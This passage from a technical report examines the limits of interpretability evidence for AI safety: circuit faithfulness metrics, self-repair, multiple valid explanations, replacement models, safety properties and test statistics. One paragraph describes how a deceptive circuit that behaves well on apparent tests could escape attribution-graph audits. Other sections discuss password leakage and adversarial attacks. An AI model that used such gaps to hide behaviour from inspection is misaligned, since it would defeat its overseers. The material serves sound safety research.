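Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each find the answer, and either one is enough. A researcher who found only the first would have a perfectly faithful circuit and half of the explanation. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

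$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, let $K$ be the whole first circuit. Nothing is left of the researcher's account, but the model still answers correctly, so the gap is large.

Minimality guards against padding. For every component $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

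is large. The set $K$ is there because a component with a backup seems useless until the backup is gone too.

The circuit for "Mary" passed the minimality test, though for some heads the effect was as low as 1 percent of the original logit difference. Completeness is harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, or one type of head at a time, from both the circuit and the model, the results stayed close. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. The gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the account evidently leaves out something the model does on this task. These subsets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

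They also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the logits of names. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But tests on random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete, so someone who measured only faithfulness would have preferred the worse explanation.

### The score depends on how the rest is removed

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the faithfulness test on the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. They scored faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. On this scale, the original result is 87 percent.

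| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections between components instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Swap in outputs from one other sentence instead of an average | lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only the specified ones | lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts, instead of dividing the two averages | much higher |

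The last change can substantially alter the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 percent, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75 and 200, gives about 138 percent.

Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at specific token positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. With that method, the median score was well over 100 percent, so the parts left out of the circuit must, on balance, reduce the preference for the correct name.

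There may be no procedure that gives the true score, because different procedures can test different things. Miller and colleagues looked at a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. It outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing what this connection carries with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, so by that test it is. Using zeros tests how the model computes the share, while using the value from another input tests how it does so given that it already knows the positions. In the same way, ablating with zeros would bring into the circuit for "Mary" whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all,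 while ablating with averages would leave that out.

### Averages and worst cases

Even with a fixed procedure, the score varied widely between prompts. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. The circuit also did better on sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary ... John gave") than on those that name the giver second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2. The method was applied to four kinds of sentence, and each resulting circuit scored higher when the giver was named first. Miller and colleagues point out that high and low scores can cancel out, so a circuit may look faithful on average but match the model on few individual prompts.

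For a safety claim, the worst cases matter more than the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the worst cases in three published circuits. The first is the circuit for "Mary". The second completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, names the next parameter in the description of a Python function. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values. They ran the circuit on all million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

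| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| "Mary" | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The circuit for years did best. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its worst cases arose because a late year such as 94 leaves few valid answers and the replacement prompt allowed nearly all of them. The circuit for "Mary" failed most badly on sentences where the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, though they did not trace them. Their test is harsher than the original because the replacement prompt could mention a different place and object, not only different names. But they tested only eight objects, and they expect larger failures on others.

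They also worked out how many samples such a test needs. Draw $n$ independent prompts, sort the divergences, and take the value at the $(p+\varepsilon)$ point of the sorted list as an estimate $\hat{x}_p$ for the true $p$-th percentile $x_p$. The probability that the estimate is high enough is

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,049 prompts, the value at the 99.5 percent point is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95 percent probability. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 percent probability and a tenth of the margin, the number rises to 31,236. No sample size bounds the worst prompt of all, which is the one an attacker would look for.

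### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues accidentally found the biggest obstacle to ablation tests, which is that other heads can take over from the ablated ones. To check that they had found every name mover, they ablated the three they knew of together, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads then had the largest direct effect on the answer. In the intact model, only four of these backup name movers had behaved much like name movers. Of the rest, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. A researcher studying only the intact model would probably not have recognised all eight as backups.

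They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also disturbs the later layers that read the output, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

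The reason is self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer added more to the answer than it had before. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also compensated by lowering it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of what the ablation removed.

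A toy model from the same study makes clear why this is so awkward. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a component that normally equals $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. Consider two versions of the later component $f$:

$$f = -x \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ablating $x$ by setting it to zero has no effect on $y$ in either network. In the first, $y$ stays at zero because $f$ always erases $x$. In the second, $y$ stays at $u$ because $f$ replaces the missing $x$. Yet $x$ contributes nothing to the output of the first network, while in the second it produces all of the output when it isn't ablated.

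Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, mainly in the Pythia models. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that on some tokens the model predicted better without the head.

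Heads in the very last layer showed it as well, though no later head or MLP was there to compensate. Part of the repair turned out to come from the rescaling step that the report of a head's contribution usually holds fixed. Before converting the residual stream to logits, the model divides it by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

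$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2 percent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to this step, and it needs no backup mechanism at all.

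Self-repair may also explain why, in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads once they froze the attention patterns of the others. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had not been attending there begins to. The result fits this hypothesis well, though they did not identify the compensating heads.

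Some compensation happens even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers write to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to write partly the opposite of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer's output in such a model therefore also removes much of the correction to it, and the measured effect is the net result of both changes. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so this correction can't explain the backup name movers.

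If removing a component changes nothing, the component may do nothing, it may do the whole job but have a backup, or the next layers may mostly cancel its output. A safety team that ablates a few heads and sees a harmful behaviour continue could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that those heads aren't responsible. Even if the behaviour stops on the team's test prompts, later heads might still restore it on others, since the amount of repair differs so much between prompts. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did, stops those heads from compensating by attending somewhere new, so the result comes closer to measuring what the removed head does in the intact model. Finding out what the model can do without that head requires removing heads in combination, and the number of combinations becomes a problem, as it did for completeness.

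### More than one account can fit

Even if a circuit passes all of these tests, another circuit might pass them too. A similar worry arose earlier about attention weights, which many researchers had begun to read as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the rest of the model into account. Barez and colleagues treat the exchange as part of a longer debate over methods that explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the input. Circuit researchers went beyond attention weights by intervening on the model, but they again had to ask whether other explanations would fit equally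 well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could list the alternative explanations of how it works. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked which of these the network uses, and where.

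They first tried finding circuits and then interpreting them, as Wang and colleagues had done. They ran every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons with logic gates that matched the neurons' activity, for a total of more than 45,000 accounts of six hidden neurons.

They then went in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They used a stricter test, which replaces an internal value with the one from another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks that the two outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

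As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts found by the first route rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to use their parameters for many purposes, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one account.

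These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because circuits that differ by one neuron count as separate circuits. The networks also have no attention heads, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that someone would have to show that it does.

Some evidence suggests that accounts of language models are less arbitrary. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces a method that makes no interventions. It works backwards from the predicted token, dividing the credit for it among the components that contributed. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all three connections between types of head that Wang and colleagues had found with path patching, including whether each runs through the query, the key or the value. Two such different methods would be unlikely to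 agree like this if the circuit were an artefact of path patching. But Chen and colleagues were testing their method against a known answer, and recovering one account doesn't rule out others.

Later research can also describe the same heads differently. Wang and colleagues concluded that the inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* later found that the signal depends on whether the name came before or after the word "and". The two descriptions make the same predictions on the original sentences, so no faithfulness score on those sentences could have distinguished them.

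Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that none of this matters much, because an explanation is good if it lets us predict and control what the model does, and several can be good at once. They describe a dispute over a popular patching method. Critics warned that the method could work by activating pathways that are dormant in ordinary use. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

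An engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes on a known kind of prompt can use whichever account works. That is less reassuring when the account must also hold for inputs nobody has tried. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so two perfect accounts of it can't disagree about the output. Two accounts of a language model can agree on every test sentence and disagree on the next one. For example, an account based on a name's position and one based on whether the name comes before or after "and" disagree once a sentence joins the names in another way. If one account implies that the model will never leak a password and the other implies that it sometimes will, their usefulness so far doesn't show which is right.

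### Readable stand-ins for a model

A replacement model raises the question of uniqueness in a sharper form, because it is a second network that researchers build to be readable and then study in place of the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the one behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. It keeps the model's attention layers and replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained dictionary whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the stand-in for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

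$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Training makes $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the real output while keeping most features inactive. This objective does not require the features to compute the output the way the MLPs do.

The largest version for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original chose the correct token with a probability below 80 percent, so easy cases don't inflate the figure. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the exact error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling. The result matches the original's output perfectly, but only because they built it to match. They compare it to approximating a curve near one point.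 The line $6x - 9$ has the same value and slope as $x^2$ at $x = 3$, but at $x = 5$ it gives 21 instead of 25.

The researchers say that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they change features and compare how the two models respond. The original model's responses were mostly consistent with the graphs in direction and kind. They also prune each graph to make it readable, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains.

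Someone searching such graphs for a deceptive circuit, such as one that makes a model behave well whenever the text looks like a test, could miss it in several ways. If the circuit is active only on rare inputs, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the transcoder's training error, so the dictionary may have no features for it. On a prompt where the circuit does act, its contribution would then be in the error terms, which can't be traced back because they have no inputs in the graph. If the circuit works by changing where heads attend, the frozen attention patterns hide the cause, although QK attribution can now recover some of it. The circuit might also depend on weak connections that pruning removes, or on interference weights that matter only on unusual text. Finally, each graph covers a single prompt, which may not activate the circuit.

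A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one. If a graph contains a suspicious feature, researchers can suppress that feature in the original model and see whether the behaviour changes, as Kamath and colleagues did with the "correct answer" feature. If they find no suspicious feature, they have nothing to suppress, and their only evidence about the original model is that the stand-in resembles it on the prompts they tried.

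## What a safety or security property asserts

The claim that a model never reveals a password is of a kind that computer scientists have already defined for ordinary programs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat each run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set, so a single run outside the set makes the claim false, however rare that run is.

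A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Formally, if a run $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then at some step $i$ the damage is done and no continuation $\beta$ can undo it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i \beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run. Leaking a password fits this definition, because nothing the model writes afterwards takes the password back. "The model eventually answers" does not fit, since an answer could always still come. Alpern and Schneider call that kind of claim a liveness property, and they prove that every property combines a safety part with a liveness part. The distinction matters in practice because the proofs differ. To prove a safety property, one usually finds a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing.

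*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to text. It starts with a set of harmful responses such that any continuation of a harmful response is also harmful. Nobody can list the whole set, so an "oracle" decides whether a response belongs to it. The oracle may be a list of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier or a person. The safety claim is only as reliable as the oracle. For example, an oracle that checks for the exact password would miss the password spelled backwards.

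There is a further complication for language models, which usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling procedure discards improbable tokens, a model can in principle write any text at all. "Never" therefore has to mean one of two things. Either the model always picks the most probable token and no prompt leads to the password, or the probability of a leak stays below some small $\varepsilon$ for every prompt in a stated set $X$:

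$$\max_{x \in X}\; \Pr[\text{leak} \mid x] \le \varepsilon .$$

In this report, a security property is a safety property that must hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. In a draft textbook chapter, Schneider (2007) uses the term more broadly, to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is the hardest of these to define in terms of single runs. Schneider's example is a program that sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if a private variable is 1. The program never copies the private value, but anyone who reads the public variable learns it. Similarly, a model might refuse to print a password but truthfully answer whether its first letter comes before M. Five such questions are enough to identify any letter of the alphabet, so a proof that the model never prints the password would not show that the password stays secret.

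### Explanations, tests, monitors and certificates

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance comes in degrees and can combine several kinds of evidence. A certificate is more demanding because it must be a proof or bound that other people can check and that covers every input in a stated set.

| Evidence | Example for the password | What it covers |
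|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of the heads that copy the password when a user asks for it | How the leak arises on prompts like those studied |
| Test result | No leak on 10,000 prompts | Those prompts and, statistically, the source they came from |
| Monitor | A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it | Replies the model actually writes, if the filter recognises the leak |
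| Certificate | A proof that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model write the password | Every such prompt, whether or not anyone has tried it |

A safety property is a claim about every input in a set, whereas an explanation describes how a behaviour arises on inputs like the ones researchers studied. If the set includes everything an attacker could type, a property that holds for the whole set also holds for any input the attacker chooses. A claim about most inputs, or about the average input, may be false for the input an attacker chooses.

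Guarantees are usually hard to get, but monitors can provide some. Schneider describes a reference monitor as a program that intercepts certain operations requested by another program and can block them. If a filter checks every reply for the exact password and blocks any match, no user ever receives a reply containing that string. The operator can prove this by examining the filter, which is a short program, without understanding the model. But the model could still write half of the password in one reply and half in the next. A trained classifier might catch this, but to guarantee that it would, the operator would need to know what the classifier does on every input.

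Schneider also gives a reason to value explanations. People can base assurance on how a system was developed or who developed it, but Schneider thinks "an argument that largely ignores how or why a system works" cannot compel belief. Schneider also warns that evidence that a system resists particular attacks does not show that it resists a particular attacker, because nobody knows how to identify every attack the attacker might try.

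### A mechanism that everyone could read

Cryptography has a famous case in which people understood every step of a mechanism and still overlooked an attack. A cryptographic protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, for example one that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, point out that such protocols often have only two to five messages, and yet people routinely find errors in well-known ones years after publication. One of their examples is a protocol that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, it needs three messages:

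1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob returns Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it.

This works because only Bob could have read Alice's number, so the reply must come from Bob, and only Alice could have read Bob's. The explanation is correct as long as Alice is trying to reach Bob. But suppose she opens a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her first message for Bob and sends it on. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply but forwards it to Alice, who decrypts it, takes Bob's number for Charlie's, and sends it to Charlie. Charlie can now complete the exchange with Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two grandmasters by post and relaying each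 one's moves to the other.

According to the tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), Gavin Lowe discovered this attack 17 years after the protocol appeared. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) notes that the original designers assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not one of the participants. Such an intruder cannot carry out Lowe's attack. The same three messages are therefore secure against some adversaries but not others, and whether the attack counts as a failure depends on which adversary the security claim covers. A security property is incomplete until it specifies that adversary.

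The repair is to include the participants' names in the messages. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a program called a model checker to find the attack and then to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. Lowe also proved that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too, which extends the result to all the cases the computer did not check. Interpretability researchers have no comparable proof for extending a result from a set of prompts to all prompts.

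### What 10,000 tests without a failure establish

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on prompts drawn independently from some source. The probability that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean tests, set this to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives 3.7 in 10,000 at the same confidence.) The true rate may be zero, but the results are also consistent with about 300,000 failures in a billion uses on prompts from the same source.

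Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats failure rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ as too low to estimate by plain sampling. Engineers of aircraft software had already faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most $10^{-9}$. If the system just met this standard, a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

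Language models are easier to test than flight computers because a tester can run many copies quickly and read off the probability of each token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses these probabilities to estimate risk from fewer samples. It draws responses from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful text more often, and corrects for the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce harmful output, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to a larger set of queries. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. They are useful for planning, but they assume that the test queries and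 the later ones come from the same source.

An attacker breaks that assumption. Suppose one prompt in ten million leaks the password. Then 10,000 random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the failure rate on the attacker's prompts is 100 percent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes image classifiers that are more accurate than people on ordinary images, but that an adversary can often reduce to random guessing by altering the images in chosen ways.

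Testers should attack the system themselves, but whether they find its failures then depends on their skill. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed adversary is relevant only to the extent that the adversary would find failures that exist. The researchers suspected that some defences only hid failures from the attack used to evaluate them, and when they designed other attacks, accuracy fell dramatically. Averages are also misleading. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that if a classifier withstands attacks on 90 percent of images, that figure doesn't measure how it performs on the images that are easiest to attack.

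Proving that a failure is possible is much easier, since one example is enough. Nazeri and colleagues use this to compute a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They search the tree of possible responses, guided by a direction in the residual stream that seems to represent harmfulness, and add up the model's own probabilities for the harmful responses they find. The bound holds with certainty even if they have misinterpreted the direction, because that would only make them find fewer harmful responses. To compute an upper bound in the same way, they would have to show that nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to harmless responses, and there are far too many possible responses to check.

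### A guarantee for an idealised induction head

A mathematical derivation can cover inputs that nobody has tried, and the induction head is simple enough to attempt one. On the text "A B ... A", the head should attend from the second A to B. Suppose it can attend to $n$ tokens, and that B's score exceeds each of the other $n-1$ scores by at least a margin $m$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_B}$ gives B's weight as

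$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne B} e^{\,s_j - s_B}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-m}} .$$

Each of the $n-1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-m}$. If every other token scores exactly $m$ below B, the weight equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved without assuming more.

This result is a small certificate. It holds for every text that satisfies the premise, including one an attacker writes. It also shows how much the length of the text matters. With a margin of 8, B's weight is at least 0.97 when the head can attend to 101 tokens, but the guaranteed weight falls to 0.03 at 100,001 tokens. To guarantee a weight of $w$, the margin must be at least

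$$m = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For a weight of 0.9, this is about 9.1 at a thousand tokens and 16.0 at a million.

The explanation of induction heads is that B's key encodes the preceding token and the query matches it, so B should usually get the highest score. This doesn't establish the premise that B leads by at least 8 on every text, or guarantee a lead of any other size. A head that seems regular can also have exceptions, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention to years stopped at 1986.

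The premise can fail even when the mechanism works as described. Suppose an attacker adds "A C" to the text nine times. Each C also follows an A, so the idealised head gives it the same score as B. The margin is then zero, and B's weight is at most one tenth. The head is still continuing patterns that are in the text. To exclude this case, the guarantee has to state which texts it covers, for example those in which A has occurred only once before.

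### Why the length of the input has to be limited

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that no achievable margin makes the guarantee hold for texts of every length in standard transformers whose heads can attend to the whole text. If $\delta$ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The vocabulary is finite, each MLP turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors, and attention only averages them, so $\delta$ stays below some fixed limit however long the text is. Every token's weight therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

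They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 81.3 percent with 256, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Making softmax sharper when the head's attention was too spread out raised the last figure only to 14.0 percent. A researcher who studied this head on sets of 16 would have correctly concluded that it attends sharply to the maximum in those sets.

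Real models have a maximum input length, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for them. Whether one is possible depends on how large the scores can get. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average $\delta$, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, was 5.69 in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. By the formula above, with $\delta$ in place of $m$ as an upper limit, a head with that spread can put at most about 7 percent of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. The largest $\delta$ in Gemma 7B was 32.74, which would allow sharp attention over far longer texts than any current model accepts. But the guarantee depends on the smallest gap between the highest and second-highest scores over all permitted texts, which may be much smaller than $\delta$.

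### From the attention weight to the output

Even a weight close to 1 doesn't guarantee that the model predicts B. Consider some rival token $t$, and hold the final rescaling of the residual stream fixed. Suppose that:

- copying B with full weight would raise B's logit relative to $t$'s by at least $g$;
- full weight on any other token would favour $t$ over B by at most $h$;
- everything else in the model together favours $t$ over B by at most $r$.

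Then the difference between the two logits satisfies

$$\ell_B - \ell_t \;\ge\; w\,g - (1-w)\,h - r .$$

Suppose $g = h = 5$. At 101 tokens, where $w$ is at least 0.97, the first two terms total at least 4.7, so B is guaranteed to beat $t$ if $r$ is below 4.7. At 100,001 tokens, where $w$ is only guaranteed to be at least 0.03, those terms could total as little as −4.7, so B is not guaranteed to beat $t$ even if the rest of the model contributes nothing.

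The account of the induction head mostly describes $w$ and $g$ on typical texts. A proof needs the worst values of $w$, $g$ and $h$ over the whole stated set of texts. It also needs $r$, which an explanation of this head does not describe. In GPT-2 small, $r$ has to cover every other head and MLP, including the copy-suppression head, which would work directly against B.

An operator who wants a password never to appear needs the opposite inequality, a proven upper limit on how far the whole model can raise the password's logits on any permitted prompt. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so every head that can attend to the password gives it some, and the proof has to include all of those heads, whether or not anyone has explained them.

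## Why access to the weights does not establish safety

Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2, Llama or Pythia, and so obtain all the numbers that a proof about these models would need. It is tempting to conclude that such a model can't hide anything, and that somebody would have noticed if it were dangerous. Written out in full, the argument from access to safety has seven premises:

1. The architecture is public.
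2. Anyone concerned can inspect the weights.
3. Researchers have explained the parts.
4. Their explanations cover the whole computation.
5. The explanations hold on all relevant inputs.
6. There is a way to define the unwanted behaviour in terms of the mechanism.
7. The deployed system, with its tools, prompts and later training, is the one that the researchers analysed.

If all seven premises were true, someone could at least start to check whether the model ever behaves in the unwanted way. A person who has the weights and knows how attention heads route information has established the first two premises and part of the third.

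### From readable weights to a complete account

An inspector who has the weights can run the model on any prompt and compute every attention weight exactly. Explaining what the heads and MLPs do is harder. Researchers have studied some cases well, such as the induction heads of small attention-only models, but for most heads they have at most a few examples of what the head does, and they understand the MLPs even less.

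An account of the whole computation would also have to include the error terms that sparse dictionaries leave and the connections that ordinary text never activates. Even then, a different account might fit the same behaviour equally well. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what we understand about how they do it. They warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

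### Inputs, definitions and the deployed system

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often an audit misses a failure. They planted secrets in language models and ran each model on all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, so they knew which prompts leaked. Thirty pairings of a model with a secret leaked at least once. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would on average have missed every leak in 41 percent of those pairings. In those cases, someone who studied the model's mechanism on the same 256 prompts would have had no leak to explain.

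Defining a leak by its mechanism is also difficult. If a leak occurs when some head attends to the password and copies it, a model that attends to the password in order to refuse would count as leaking, while a model that describes the password in other words might not. Feng and Stiller instead define leaks by the output, using a "judge" program that can also recognise paraphrases, translations and encodings. But their analysis can't cover leaks that no efficient program would recognise. Before using a definition based on the mechanism, we have to prove that no leak can happen without that mechanism.

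Finally, the system that people use may behave differently from the one that researchers analysed. An operator adds instructions, connects tools that insert text, and may train the model further. Even how the computer schedules the work can matter. Feng and Stiller ran their fine-tuned models on the same prompts one at a time and in batches. For one of the 48 pairings, the model leaked under one method but not the other. The likely cause is rounding, since a computer may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes several prompts together. Rerunning the prompts one at a time in the same order reproduced every output.

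### Public designs and trusted designs

Decades of open-source software show that publishing a design does little to guarantee that it is safe. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, had a fault that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, even though anyone could read the faulty code. Source code is also much easier to read than weights, because people write it for other people to maintain.

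Cryptographers publish their ciphers on principle, but they trust a cipher because capable people have tried and failed to break it and because proofs connect its security to problems that nobody can solve quickly, not because it is public. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, researchers had been free to try to break it since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. In 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, working with the company's model Mythos Preview, found a better attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to recover a key in the smallest version fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, about 67 million times less. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers withdrew HAWK within a day of the public announcement.

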